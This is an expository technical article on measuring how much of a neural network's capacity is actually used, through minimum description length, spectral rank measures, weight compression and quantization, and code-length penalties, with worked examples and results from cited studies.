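# Minimum description length and compression as measures of the capacity a neural network uses

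## What it means for a network to use its capacity

Minimum description length (MDL) is a principle of statistical inference that Jorma Rissanen introduced in 1978. It treats learning as data compression. The best model of a dataset is the one that minimizes the total number of bits needed to specify the model and then to specify the data with the model's help.

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights, which are set during training through repeated small corrections. Large networks have billions of them, and many may contribute nothing to the output. *Bridging Kolmogorov Complexity and Deep Learning* (Shaw, Cohan and colleagues, 2025) cites many earlier compression methods whose success suggests that a network's true complexity can be far lower than its parameter count. Description length can measure this gap in bits.

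### Four sizes of the same network

Parameter count is the number of weights. Storage size is that number times the bits stored per weight, so a language model with 8 billion parameters takes about 32 gigabytes at 32 bits per weight and 16 gigabytes at 16 bits. Capacity usually means the most information that a network of a given shape could store if it were trained only to store information. Used capacity is the information in the weights that a particular trained network needs to keep its behaviour within a stated loss tolerance on stated data. Loss is the error score that training reduces, and the loss tolerance is the rise in that score, or the change in outputs, that the measurer will accept.

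Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured the maximum by training GPT-style language models on strings of random tokens (the word fragments that such models read). No random string helps to predict another, so a model can predict the training strings better than chance only if it has stored information about them. As the dataset grew, the total stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter. If that figure holds for models much larger than the ones they trained, the maximum for the 8-billion-parameter model would be about 3.6 gigabytes.

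The maximum number of bits a network can store per parameter depends on the set-up, so a figure measured in one set-up may not hold in another. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) puts the maximum at roughly 0.785 bits per parameter for models trained on randomly labelled data. In *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?*, Tan, Du and Feng (2026) studied adapters, small sets of new weights trained on top of a frozen model. With about 37,000 trainable parameters, an adapter stored 3.06 bits per parameter when it modified the feed-forward layers and 2.03 when it modified the attention layers. Only the ceiling set by numerical precision can be known without an experiment. As *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (2026) points out, a 16-bit weight cannot hold more than 16 bits.

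None of this determines how much of its capacity a given network uses. Tan and colleagues also trained the same adapter to do three-digit addition in two ways, by imitating worked answers and by reinforcement learning, which rewards the model's own correct attempts. At equal accuracy, the adapter trained by imitation held about three times as much information specific to its training examples.

### How a parameter can be idle

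An idle parameter is a weight, or a direction in weight space, that can change freely without changing the network's behaviour more than the loss tolerance allows. Idleness has several causes, and a measure that detects one may miss the others.

A dead unit is the simplest example of unused capacity. If a hidden unit outputs zero on every input, its outgoing weights are always multiplied by zero and can take any value, while its incoming weights can change as long as the unit stays off. Dewulf, Pai and colleagues (2026), in *Aurora*, looked for units that are dead in practice, with tiny activations that further training would barely update. They found about 5,630 among the 524,288 feed-forward units of Rnj-1, an open model with 8.3 billion parameters. In the first layer of another open model, Laguna-XS.2, 28.6% of the units met the same criteria. Nearly all the units that were dead on one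 dataset were dead on all the others, which covered web text, code and mathematics. They describe the survey as preliminary. Some training methods make a larger share of units inactive. With the sparsity penalty that *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (2026) recommends, more than 30% of feed-forward units stayed inactive through a whole training step of about a million tokens.

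Weights can also trade off against each other. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive inputs through and turn negative ones into zero. For any positive number c,

w₂ · max(0, w₁x) = (w₂/c) · max(0, c·w₁x),

so multiplying the incoming weights by c and dividing the outgoing ones by c changes nothing. Neither weight is idle on its own, but one combination of them is. Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026), in *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, worked out what this is worth. They counted how many functions it takes to have one within a distance ε of everything a given architecture can compute with bounded weights. With S parameters and H hidden units, the count grows as ε to the power −(S−H), not −S. In bits, each halving of ε adds S−H bits to the cost of naming a function, one fewer for every hidden unit. Reordering the units of a layer also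 leaves the function alone, which for a single hidden layer of 1,000 units saves about 8,500 bits, once.

These savings are small. A network with 100 inputs, 1,000 hidden ReLU units and one output has 102,001 parameters, and rescaling removes 1,000 of them. Attention layers have more freedom because their query and key matrices act only through their product. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) describes how multiplying one of them by any invertible matrix can be undone by applying the inverse to the other. For an attention head of dimension 128 in a model of width 4,096, this removes 16,384 of roughly a million parameters, or 1.6%. Deng and colleagues proved that for ReLU networks, rescaling and reordering are the only suitably smooth maps of the whole parameter space that preserve the function. If a network has a lot of redundancy, most of it must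 therefore come from something other than exact symmetry, such as weight changes that offset each other only approximately or only on the data the network receives.

A weight may also never have moved from its starting value. The best-documented cases come from fine-tuning, where the starting point is an already trained model rather than a random one. Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, compared published models before and after reinforcement learning and found 68.5% to 96% of the weights unchanged, treating differences of up to 0.00001 as zero. The result depends heavily on that threshold. *What Broke & Why* (2026) counts a weight as changed only if it moved by more than one percent of the standard deviation of its weight matrix, and by that standard no weight changed in either of the two runs it reports.

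Weights that training leaves unchanged can still be useful. Pretrained weights carry everything the model learned earlier, and even random weights can pass signals along. In experiments by Tan and colleagues, an adapter on a frozen network with random weights stored 3.23 bits per parameter once a single extra number could rescale the outputs. Unchanged weights are unused only in the sense that the latest training put no information into them, so anyone who has the starting values needs no further information to reconstruct them.

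Finally, a network may use only the leading digits of a weight. When Morris and colleagues doubled the precision of their models from 16 bits to 32, capacity rose only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per parameter. But Abudy, Well and colleagues (2025) warn in *A Minimum Description Length Approach to Regularization in Neural Networks* that even a numerically small weight can carry information in its trailing digits, and that in principle one weight could encode an entire training corpus.

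### Codes and code length

Description length is the number of bits needed to specify an object under an agreed code, so it depends on which code is chosen. A prefix code gives each message a string of bits that is not the beginning of any other message's string, so a receiver can tell where each message ends without separators. Grünwald's *A Tutorial Introduction to the Minimum Description Length Principle* gives a three-letter example in which a is coded as 0, b as 10 and c as 11.

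A code can have only a few short codewords. Once 0 stands for a, no other codeword may start with 0, which rules out half of all possible bit strings. A codeword of length L uses up a share 2⁻ᴸ of the strings, and the shares cannot add up to more than one. This is the Kraft inequality. Probabilities have the same limit, so choosing code lengths amounts to choosing probabilities. An event of probability p gets a codeword of −log₂ p bits, apart from rounding. These lengths give the shortest messages on average if the probabilities are right. The average length, the sum of −p log₂ p over all events, is the entropy. With probabilities of one half, one quarter and one quarter, the three-letter code averages exactly 1.5 bits per letter, which equals the entropy.

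The same rule turns a classifier into a code. If a network assigns probability p to the correct label, encoding that label takes −log₂ p bits, and the sum over a dataset is the total cross-entropy loss in bits.

The receiver must have the network first, though. A two-part code therefore sends the model and then the data, with a total length of L(model) + L(data given model). Suppose that fine-tuning changed 2,000 of 10,000 weights, and a sender wants to tell a receiver which ones. Under one model, every weight had an even chance of changing. This model has no parameters, and the sender uses one bit per weight to state whether it changed. Under a second model, each weight changed with probability q, and the sender must also use bits to state q.

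| Model | Bits for the model | Bits for the data | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Even chance | 0 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| q = 1/4 (2 binary digits) | 2 | 7,320 | 7,322 |
| q = 13/64 (6 binary digits) | 6 | 7,220 | 7,226 |
| q ≈ 1/5 (14 binary digits) | 14 | 7,219 | 7,233 |

The model with a parameter gives a much shorter total description than the even-chance model, and the total is shortest when q is stated to six binary digits. Eight more digits would add eight bits and save less than one. If fine-tuning had changed 5,050 of the weights, even a perfect q would have saved less than one bit, and the even-chance model would have given the shorter total. With q at 13/64, it takes 0.33 bits to record that a weight is unchanged, while the weight itself occupies 16 bits on disk.

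Real networks show the same trade-off. Abudy and colleagues evolved small networks to predict strings made of some number of a's followed by the same number of b's. The network selected for total description length took 139 bits to describe, plus 1,529 bits to encode the training data using its predictions. A network selected for fit alone, under a cap on its size, took 430 bits plus 1,488. Describing the second network took 291 more bits but saved only 41 bits on the training data. On an exhaustive test set, its loss was 13% above the theoretical optimum, while the smaller network's was within 0.1%.

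For larger networks, the difficulty is L(model). In *The Description Length of Deep Learning Models*, Blier and Ollivier (2018) note that a million weights at 32 bits each take 32 million bits. That is about 200 times the number of bits needed to send the labels of CIFAR-10, a standard set of 50,000 training images in ten classes, without a model. A better code has to round the weights. In *Does Compression Imply Generalization?*, Yang, Shi and colleagues (2026) point out that the choice of precision shifts the balance between the two parts of the code.

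The Kolmogorov complexity of an object is the length of the shortest program that prints it and then halts. Changing the programming language changes this length by at most a constant. Kolmogorov complexity is uncomputable because no program can find the shortest program for every object. A real compressor produces a valid description, but a shorter one may exist that nobody has found, so every practical description length of a network is an upper bound on its Kolmogorov complexity. For example, a million starting weights drawn from a seeded random-number generator appear incompressible under any ordinary statistical code, yet a very short program containing the generator and its seed can reproduce them.

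### Used relative to what

A figure for used capacity is meaningful only under fixed conditions, including the loss tolerance and the data on which behaviour is checked. A sender needs six digits of q if the data may take one extra bit to encode, but only two if it may take 102 extra bits. *How Programming Concepts and Neurons Are Shared in Code Language Models* (2025) identifies about 400 units for each programming language that respond mainly to that language and perhaps one other. A check that leaves out those languages could wrongly count these units as unused.

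The last is the prior, the distribution over weights that sender and receiver share before any message is sent. A weight that fine-tuning did not change takes a fraction of a bit to send if both hold the original model, and its full code length if they do not. Shaw and colleagues stress that the prior determines the description length, and that one can choose any prior for a given architecture. But one must choose it before seeing the trained weights because, as Grünwald observes, a code designed after seeing the data can always encode them as a single 1.

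Parameter counting treats every weight equally. The alternatives include effective rank, which summarises how evenly a matrix's singular values are spread; bits-back coding, in which a weight's code length depends only on the precision it needs; and prequential codes, which send the data so that the receiver can repeat the training. These measures can be compared by whether idle parameters add almost nothing to the total and other parameters add to it in proportion to how much the network uses them.

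## Counting with rank and singular values

A weight matrix can have millions of entries and still do something simple. If every row is a multiple of the same row, for example, the matrix responds to only one direction in its input. Spectral counts estimate how many directions a matrix uses. They start from the singular value decomposition (SVD), which writes any matrix W as a sum of one-direction pieces:

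W = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + σ₃u₃v₃ᵀ + …

The number of pieces equals the smaller dimension of the matrix. The v's are perpendicular unit vectors in the input space, and the u's are the same in the output space. The singular values σ are never negative, and the list of them in decreasing order is called the spectrum of the matrix. In *Finding Usable Weight Mechanisms with Tiled SVD*, Manvi and Tajreen (2026) interpret each piece as a trigger (v), a write (u) and a strength (σ). The layer takes the dot product of its input with v, multiplies the result by σ, and adds that much of u to its output.

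Keeping only the k largest pieces gives the closest approximation to W that k pieces allow. The squared error, summed over all entries, equals the sum of the squares of the dropped singular values. The approximation can also save storage, since k pieces of an m × n matrix require k(m + n) numbers instead of mn. For a square matrix, this saves storage only when k is less than half the width.

### Rank, effective rank and stable rank

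The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values. Exact rank reveals little about a trained network, because even slight noise makes every singular value positive. According to *SETOL* (2025), well-trained rectangular layers should have full rank. The usual fix is numerical rank, which counts only the singular values above some cutoff, but the result depends on the cutoff.

Roy and Vetterli (2007), in *The Effective Rank*, wanted a version of rank for signal processing that could vary smoothly, because gradient methods cannot minimise a whole number. They divided each singular value by the sum of them all and took the exponential of the entropy of these shares:

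pᵢ = σᵢ / (σ₁ + σ₂ + …), effective rank = exp(−Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ)

If k singular values are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is k, and any unevenness among those k values lowers it. Rescaling the matrix or rotating its inputs or outputs doesn't change it. Roy and Vetterli used a result that Campbell published in 1960 to interpret the effective rank. If random vectors have variances along M perpendicular axes equal to the singular values, a product of R such vectors has Mᴿ coefficients, but some smaller number K is enough to approximate it with vanishing error. As R grows, the R-th root of K approaches the effective rank. In this sense, the effective rank is the average number of dimensions that matter per vector.

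Stable rank works with squares and compares everything with the largest singular value:

stable rank = (σ₁² + σ₂² + …) / σ₁²

It never exceeds the effective rank, which never exceeds the rank. The two can differ widely, as in the second row.

| Ten singular values | Rank | Effective rank | Stable rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| all equal to 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| one of 10, nine of 1 | 10 | 5.7 | 1.09 |
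| one of 10, nine of 0.01 | 10 | 1.07 | 1.00 |

The nine smaller values in the second row make up 9/19 of the sum but only 9/109 of the sum of squares, so they barely affect stable rank. Which measure is more useful depends on whether the network needs those nine directions.

Some users take effective rank too literally, as the share of a matrix in use. *Emyx* (2026), a paper on protein generation, treats a layer at 15% effective rank as working in 15% of its dimensions, with the other 85% of the spectrum contributing negligibly. By that measure, the main blocks of protein generators use 15–19% of their dimensions and those of structure predictors use 29–35%. But in the second row of the table, the effective rank is 57% of the maximum even though the nine smaller singular values are identical, so it makes no sense to call some of them active and the others negligible.

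### Comparison with a random matrix

An untrained matrix of random numbers already scores highly on these measures. For a large square matrix with independent Gaussian entries, the effective rank is about 80% of the width and the stable rank is 25%. A trained matrix's scores therefore need to be compared with this random baseline.

The Marchenko–Pastur law supplies one. If the entries of a large matrix are independent, with mean zero and standard deviation s, its singular values fall between

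s√n · (1 − √(m/n)) and s√n · (1 + √(m/n)),

where n is the longer side and m the shorter. With s = 0.02, a 4,096 × 1,024 matrix has singular values between 0.64 and 1.92. A singular value of 5 in a trained matrix of that shape would be strong evidence of structure. Users of the method model the trained matrix as signal plus noise, take the values above the upper edge as signal, and call the rest the bulk.

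Martin and Mahoney (2018), in *Implicit Self-Regularization in Deep Neural Networks*, were early to apply this baseline to trained networks. Thamm, Staats and Rosenow (2022), in *Random matrix analysis of deep neural network weight matrices*, used it as a "zero information hypothesis". They trained a network with three hidden layers of 512 units on CIFAR-10 and found that most singular values of the second layer still followed a slightly adjusted Marchenko–Pastur curve. The gaps between neighbouring values also matched the prediction for random matrices. Only the singular vectors for the largest values had visibly non-random entries. *Hessian Eigenvectors and Principal Component Analysis of Neural Network Weight Matrices* (2023) makes the stronger claim that a few singular values outside the bulk hold nearly all of a network's information.

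Thamm and colleagues were more careful. If a student network learns to copy a teacher whose weights are random, a perfect student of the same architecture also ends up with random-looking weights. The test detects no structure in them, even though the student learned every one. Agreement with the baseline is therefore only weak evidence that the weights learned nothing, although a departure from it is good evidence of learning.

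The best place to cut may also be above the edge. *Spectral Unforgetting* (2026), which applies the baseline to the difference between two sets of weights, distinguishes the edge from the threshold that gives the smallest reconstruction error. For a square matrix with known noise, the edge is 2s√n, while the best hard threshold, which Gavish and Donoho derived, is about 2.31s√n. Noise distorts the directions just above the edge so much that keeping them increases the reconstruction error.

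Two studies checked whether the singular values outside the range expected of a random matrix matter to a network's behaviour. *Small Singular Values Matter* (Staats, Thamm and Rosenow, 2024) compared singular vectors with the main directions of variation in each layer's inputs in the language models BERT, Pythia and Llama-8B. Vectors whose singular values lay outside the random range overlapped strongly with those directions, and those inside it mostly did not. The overlap is useful evidence that the outlying values matter, because the singular values are computed from the weights alone and the input directions come from data.

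In *Spectral Outliers Reveal Dominant Learned Structure in Transformer Attention*, Dewage, Pensky and colleagues (2026) set to zero all 112,458 singular values above their estimated edge in the attention matrices of Mistral-7B. Accuracy on HellaSwag, a sentence-completion test with four options, fell from 81.4% to 25.6%, which is close to guessing. For comparison, in a different model, LLaMA-2-7B, they removed as many singular values from below the edge as there were above it. Its accuracy fell only from 76.0% to 71.0%.

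The contrast is weaker than it looks because the comparison changes models and matches only the number of singular values removed, not their size. In Mistral's query matrices, the singular values above the edge held 87.5% of the total squared size, so a collapse is unsurprising. In LLaMA-3-8B, removing only 7,013 singular values below the edge from the value matrices, which carry the content that attention passes on, cut accuracy on the MMLU exam questions from 66.0% to 25.4%, again about chance. Dewage and colleagues therefore call their split a proxy.

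### Practical advantages

Spectral counts can be computed from the weights alone, without choosing a dataset or rerunning any training, so they work even for published models whose training data are secret. They also take little compute: a full SVD of a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix takes roughly 1.4 trillion arithmetic operations, about as many as an 8-billion-parameter model uses to process 90 tokens of input.

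Each matrix has its own count, so the counts can show where in a network training had the most effect. In all three models that Staats and colleagues examined, the query matrices differed more from the random baseline than the matrices that produce the attention layer's output.

The decomposition also yields directions that a researcher can inspect, unlike a single total in bits. In *Beyond Components* (2025), Ahmad, Joshi and Modi found that most attention heads in a known language-model circuit acted strongly along only a few singular directions. They could flip the model's choice of gendered pronoun by rescaling such directions. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) applies the same idea to CLIP, a model that matches images with text, and describes what its attention heads output without running any data through them.

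The directions an SVD finds depend on how the matrix is divided. Manvi and Tajreen compared an SVD of whole matrices in Gemma-2-2B with separate SVDs of blocks of columns. In the feed-forward output matrix of layer 12, a direction from a block captured on average 12.2 percentage points more of the layer's output, by squared size, than a random direction did, compared with 1.5 points more for a direction from the whole matrix.

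### Predicting the damage from compression

If spectral counts measure the capacity a network uses, they should predict how much removing its smaller components reduces its accuracy. Xu (2026), in *Predicting LLM Compression Degradation from Spectral Statistics*, tested this on Qwen3 and Gemma3 language models with 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Xu compressed attention layers, feed-forward layers or both with four SVD-based methods, measured accuracy on six benchmarks, and looked for formulas that predicted the loss of accuracy. To score a formula, Xu fitted it to all but one of the compressed models, predicted the loss for the one left out, and correlated these predictions with the measured losses.

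ASVD rescales the weights by the typical size of the activations before decomposing them. With this method, the product of mean stable rank and the share of parameters kept had a correlation of 0.890 for attention layers and 0.839 for feed-forward layers. With plain SVD, the best formula across all layer types reached only 0.280, and it contained no measure of rank.

A bound on approximation error gives a sound mathematical reason to expect some connection. Each piece of a matrix holds at most σ₁² of its squared size, so an approximation with k pieces must lose at least a share 1 − k/(stable rank). For example, a matrix with stable rank 200, cut to 50 pieces, loses at least 75% of its squared size. But the bound applies to the entries of the matrix, and the network's behaviour need not follow them. Xu also explains the product as the severity of compression times the resistance to it, but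 the first factor is the share of parameters kept, so it falls as compression gets more severe.

The statistical evidence is also weak, with only 16 to 26 data points for each combination of method and layer type. Xu chose the best of 42 prepared formulas and 20 more from an automated search, and with so many formulas and so few points, some would correlate highly by chance. Xu acknowledges that the study has no confidence intervals and does not compare the formulas with a linear function of the share kept. The results suggest that spectra help predict damage when the calculation includes activations, but they are poor evidence that the weights alone are enough.

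### Training a network to have low rank

Andriianov, Veprikov and Beznosikov (2026), in *Spectral Weight Decay*, changed the spectrum during training and watched what happened to the loss. Ordinary weight decay shrinks the weights a little at every step, multiplying all the singular values by the same factor. Spectral weight decay subtracts the same amount from each of them:

W ← Z − ηλUVᵀ

Z is the matrix after the normal training step, U and V hold its singular vectors, η is the learning rate and λ sets the strength of the shrinkage. Subtracting 0.01 hardly affects a singular value of 10 but halves one of 0.02, so the small values shrink towards zero and the spectrum becomes concentrated in the large ones.

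In a language model with 257 million parameters, a λ of 0.7 reduced mean effective rank by a factor of 2.17 compared with no decay and raised validation loss by 1.10%. In a model trained with λ = 1, Andriianov and colleagues could cut the matrices down to their effective rank with little harm, but quality fell sharply below that point. They argue that effective rank predicts a practical compression threshold. Stable rank does not, because one dominant singular value can keep it near one while many other directions remain active, as in the second row of the table above.

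Allowing a 4% rise in loss, a model with 500 million parameters could be shrunk 1.89-fold after spectral weight decay, compared with 1.14-fold after ordinary weight decay. Low rank also seemed to limit memorisation. When 60% of the labels in a training set of 3,000 handwritten digits were replaced with random ones, a network trained with spectral weight decay classified 63.6% of clean test digits correctly, compared with 45.8% for one trained with ordinary weight decay.

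This is the best evidence here that effective rank tracks something a network needs, but the threshold comes from models trained to have concentrated spectra. It also did not hold for the token embeddings, which turn tokens into vectors, or the output head, which turns vectors into token scores. Quality fell sharply even when these were cut only to their effective ranks.

The main result is also evidence against treating effective rank as a measure of used capacity. Two networks of the same size, trained on the same text, reached almost the same loss with effective ranks that differed by a factor of more than two, so ordinary training must leave effective rank well above what the task requires. Effective rank also depends on the optimizer, the rule that turns gradients into weight updates. With the same ordinary weight decay, Muon and SOAP produced higher effective ranks than the other optimizers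 tested.

### A network whose components are known

Spectral counts have succeeded most clearly on a small network that researchers can understand completely. In *Low Rank and Sparse Fourier Structure in Recurrent Networks*, Rangamani (2025) trained a recurrent network, which reads its input one token at a time, to add two numbers modulo 113. The network had a hidden state of width 256, and its training set contained 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers.

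Rangamani then varied how many singular components each weight matrix kept. Twelve were enough for 100% accuracy in the embedding matrix, the unembedding matrix and the matrix from the input to the hidden state. The fourth matrix, which carries the hidden state from one step to the next, needed 32. These components accounted for between 85% and 96% of the summed singular values. When Rangamani kept only the remaining components, accuracy dropped to 0.885%, the accuracy of random guessing among 113 answers.

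The rank is twelve because the network uses six frequencies, and each needs one direction for a cosine and one for a sine. For each frequency ω, the network represents a number a by cos(ωa) and sin(ωa), and combines these to obtain the cosine and sine of ω(a + b). The twelve singular vectors of the unembedding matrix form six pairs, each dominated by a single frequency. In other training runs, the network used six to eight frequencies, and the rank of these three matrices was always twice that number.

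In this case the spectrum shows how much of the matrix the network uses and what it uses that part for. The 256 × 113 unembedding matrix has 28,928 weights, but twelve components need only 4,428 numbers. This count doesn't measure how precisely the network needs each number, and so how many bits the numbers hold. Twelve is not a strict minimum either, since removing two of the six frequencies together left accuracy at 100%. Removing a third lowered it to 87.3%. Dropping components in order of size did not show that the network could do without two frequencies.

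### The assumption behind the method

All these counts assume that directions with larger singular values matter more to the network's behaviour. Praggastis, Brown and colleagues (2022) make this assumption explicit in *The SVD of Convolutional Weights*, where they use the singular vectors with the largest singular values to identify the features that matter most to an image classifier. They argue that an important feature must persist through many layers, so training must scale it up along the way.

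For an input x, though, one piece of a matrix contributes σ(v·x)u to the output, so its effect depends on σ, on how strongly real inputs point along v, and on what later layers do with u. ASVD uses activation data because the weights alone don't show how strongly inputs point along v. Training can also make a small singular value meaningful by pushing it down. In a rectangular matrix, all the singular values start well above zero, as in the range from 0.64 to 1.92 above, so a value far below that range may mark a direction that the network has learned to suppress. Staats and colleagues found such values in Pythia's feed-forward matrices, where removing the smallest tenth of the singular values did more damage than removing a tenth from the middle.

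## Compressing the trained weights

A direct way to measure used capacity is to compress the weights as far as the loss tolerance allows and report the size of the smallest file in bits. If a one-megabyte file is enough to rebuild a network that behaves like the original within that tolerance, the network needs at most eight million bits. Like every practical description length, this is an upper bound. Unlike singular values, it accounts for how precisely the network needs each weight.

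### Prune, round, encode, check

The usual procedure combines the three steps of *Deep Compression* (2015) with a check on the loss.

1. Prune: set the weights that matter least to zero. The simplest rule picks the smallest ones.
2. Round: move every remaining weight to the nearest point on a grid of allowed values.
3. Encode: give frequent values short codewords and rare values long ones.
4. Check: rebuild the network from the file and measure its loss. If the rise is within the tolerance, prune harder or use a coarser grid and start again. If not, keep the last file that passed.

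A layer of a million 16-bit weights might include the eight values 0.02, −0.12, 0.04, 0.27, −0.01, 0.03, 0.09 and −0.21. Pruning sets every weight with magnitude below 0.05 to zero. Rounding the rest to steps of 0.1 turns the eight weights into 0, −1, 0, 3, 0, 0, 1 and −2 steps. A prefix code can use one bit for 0, three bits each for ±1, and four bits each for ±2 and ±3. The eight weights then take 18 bits instead of 128, or 2.25 bits each. If the rest of the layer has the same proportions, the file shrinks from 2,000 kilobytes to 281, plus a few bytes for the table of codewords.

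Now suppose the tolerance is a 1% rise in loss. The losses in the table below are invented, but the bits are calculated from the share of each value. The second and third attempts use only the values 0, +1 and −1, with +1 and −1 equally common.

| Attempt | Share of zeros | Allowed values | Bits per weight | File | Rise in loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 7 | 2.25 | 281 kB | 0.2% |
| 2 | 3/4 | 3 | 1.06 | 133 kB | 0.8% |
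| 3 | 7/8 | 3 | 0.67 | 84 kB | 2.5% |

The second file is the smallest that passes, so the layer uses at most 1.06 million bits. With a tolerance of 3%, this upper bound would be 0.67 million bits.

*Deep Compression* applied its three steps to four image classifiers and made them 35 to 49 times smaller without loss of accuracy. AlexNet, an early deep image classifier, went from 240 megabytes to 6.9, or about 0.92 bits for each original 32-bit weight. But the pipeline also retrained the networks, so 6.9 megabytes is enough to describe some network with AlexNet's shape and accuracy, but not necessarily one with weights close to the originals.

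Rounding each weight to its nearest grid point wastes bits, because the nearest point may have a long codeword. Conzelmann and Bamler (2025), in *Reducing Storage of Pretrained Neural Networks by Rate-Constrained Quantization and Entropy Coding*, choose the rounded matrix Ŵ that minimises

‖WX − ŴX‖² + λR(Ŵ),

where X is a sample of the layer's inputs, R is the code length in bits and λ sets the price of a bit. In the example above, a weight of 0.16 is nearest to 0.2, which takes four bits. Rounding it to 0.1 takes three bits and raises the squared error of that weight from 0.0016 to 0.0036. If a bit is worth more than 0.002 of error, 0.1 is the better choice. On image networks, this method needed 20–40% fewer bits than NNCodec, the reference software for the international standard on network compression, at the same performance.

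The choice of compressor matters for large models too. *EntroPack* (Zhang, Duan and Chen, 2026) describes a compressor that can target any number of bits per weight, including fractions, by adjusting the spacing of its quantization grid. On a fine grid, halving the spacing adds one bit per weight. When it compressed an image generator to a target of 4 bits per weight, its weight error was about 24% lower than that of NF4, a fixed 4-bit format, and its file was smaller. Measuring the generator's capacity with NF4 would therefore have overstated it.

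### Lossless and lossy savings

Some compression methods let the original weights be recovered exactly. A weight in the common BFloat16 format has one bit for its sign, eight for an exponent that gives its rough size as a power of two, and seven for the mantissa, the binary digits that fix its exact value. Zhang, Sui and colleagues (2025), in *70% Size, 100% Accuracy*, found that recent language models use only about 40 of the 256 possible exponents, with an entropy of about 2.6 bits. The signs and mantissas were almost incompressible. The paper's format, DFloat11, gives frequent exponents short codewords and stores the other eight bits unchanged. This reduces a weight from 16 bits to about 11 and Llama-3.1-405B from 812 gigabytes to 551, and the model's outputs stay bit-for-bit identical. *ZipServ* (2026) reports exponent entropies of 2.57 to 2.74 bits in three other models. With the other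 eight bits uncompressed, this kind of code cannot get much below 10.6 bits per weight.

DFloat11 saves space by removing waste from the number format, and the amount it saves depends very little on what the network has learned. Random numbers drawn from a normal distribution also have an exponent entropy of about 2.5 bits, so an untrained network would shrink by nearly the same amount. A lossless code must also keep all seven bits of the mantissa, whether or not the network needs them.

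Lossy compression can store weights with less precision, and how far it can go without hurting performance gives some indication of how much precision the network needs. According to *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models* (2026), rounding weights to 4 bits usually preserves performance. At 3 bits the damage varies a lot with the task, the method and the size of the model, and at 2 bits it is often broad. Most of the precision in a 16-bit weight is therefore usually unnecessary. The 4-bit figure is close to the maximum of 3.6 bits per parameter that Morris and colleagues measured, but this does not mean that the models are using all their capacity, since a 4-bit format uses four bits even for a weight that contributes nothing.

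How far a network's weights can be rounded without changing its behaviour depends on how that behaviour is measured. In *Why Does Post-Training Quantization Work?*, Chen, Beyer and colleagues (2026) rounded the weights of Qwen3-32B, a language model with 32 billion parameters, to a 4-bit format without any adjustment. Average accuracy on six benchmarks fell by 0.43 percentage points, and the loss on web text rose by 0.7%. Yet the model's most likely next token changed at 10.7% of positions. The rounded model therefore counts as equivalent to the original if the loss may rise by up to 1%, but not if at most 5% of these predictions may change.

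The same experiments show that networks learn to tolerate rounding. Rounding changes random weights by almost exactly the same relative amount as trained ones. But in a randomly initialised Qwen3-32B, the resulting error in the final hidden state, the vector from which the model computes its prediction, was 5.5 times larger. The reason lies in how errors add up. Each block of the network adds an update to the hidden state, and rounding changes that update. If e is the error that a block inherits and d is the error it adds, the squared size of the total is

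‖e + d‖² = ‖e‖² + ‖d‖² + 2e·d.

In the random network, e and d are almost perpendicular, so the last term is close to zero and the errors accumulate. In the trained network, d tends to point against e. Over the first 48 of the 64 blocks, the last term cancelled 50.2% of the added errors' contribution. When Chen and colleagues removed the opposing part of d in 32 of the blocks, the final error relative to the size of the hidden state was 2.94 times larger.

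File size is an imperfect measure of what training put into the weights. Training adds information, but it also makes the network less sensitive to errors in its weights, so a network can learn more and still fit into a smaller file.

### Information hidden in digits

Pruning by size is based on the assumption that small weights matter little. Standard training penalties are based on a similar one. The L1 penalty adds the sum of the absolute weights to the loss, and the L2 penalty adds the sum of their squares. But neither the size of the weights nor the number of non-zero ones measures how much information they hold, because of the trailing digits that Abudy and colleagues warned about.

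*Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) encodes each weight as a fraction, so that weights with more digits take more bits. One bit gives the sign, and a prefix code gives the numerator and the denominator. The code for a whole number has as many 1s as the number has binary digits, then a 0, then the digits. The number 2 is 10 in binary, so its code is 11010. Similarly, 5 is 101, so its code is 1110101. With the sign bit, +2/5 takes 13 bits.

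Abudy and colleagues use the same kind of code to compare 0.1 with 0.02234. Written as fractions, 0.1 is 1/10 and takes 13 bits, while 0.02234 is 1117/50,000 and takes 57, although L1 and L2 both penalise 0.02234 less because it is smaller. Hiding an N-bit message in the binary digits of a single weight would make the numerator and denominator each about N binary digits long, so the weight would take about 4N bits. Under this code, hiding data in a weight never takes fewer bits than sending the data openly.

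Lan and colleagues tested the code on strings of a's followed by the same number of b's. They built by hand a small LSTM, a recurrent network with a memory cell, that gives the right probabilities for any length, and checked it on strings with up to 1,500 a's. The best LSTM they got from standard training first failed at 73. They then compared the hand-built network with networks that had slightly different weights, scoring them under several objectives. The correct network scored best when the penalty was the code length, but with L1, L2 or no penalty, some worse network scored better. Because they searched only a two-dimensional slice of weight space, the test can rule out an objective but can't prove that the correct network is optimal across the whole space. They also rounded the weights of trained networks to the nearest fractions with denominators of at most 1,000, so the code length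 would not have included any information in later digits.

Abudy and colleagues extended the comparison to six artificial languages. They started from a network that already solved the task and used a genetic algorithm, which makes random changes and keeps the best results, to alter its weights and structure. Each cell below gives the number of bits needed to encode the final network and the gap between its test loss and the theoretical optimum.

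| Language | Code length as penalty | L1 | L2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal numbers of a's and b's | 139 bits, 0.1% | 460 bits, 0.2% | 600 bits, 11.4% |
| Equal numbers of a's, b's and c's | 241 bits, 0.0% | 366 bits, 0.1% | 602 bits, 3.2% |
| Balanced parentheses | 113 bits, 0.1% | 753 bits, 7.5% | 1,140 bits, 10.7% |
| Balanced parentheses and brackets | 327 bits, 2.0% | 1,629 bits, 16.1% | 2,248 bits, 21.3% |
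| Nested additions | 431 bits, −0.4% | 1,268 bits, 1.0% | 1,200 bits, 1.4% |
| A small fragment of English | 414 bits, 2.0% | 1,215 bits, 12.6% | 1,330 bits, 21.0% |

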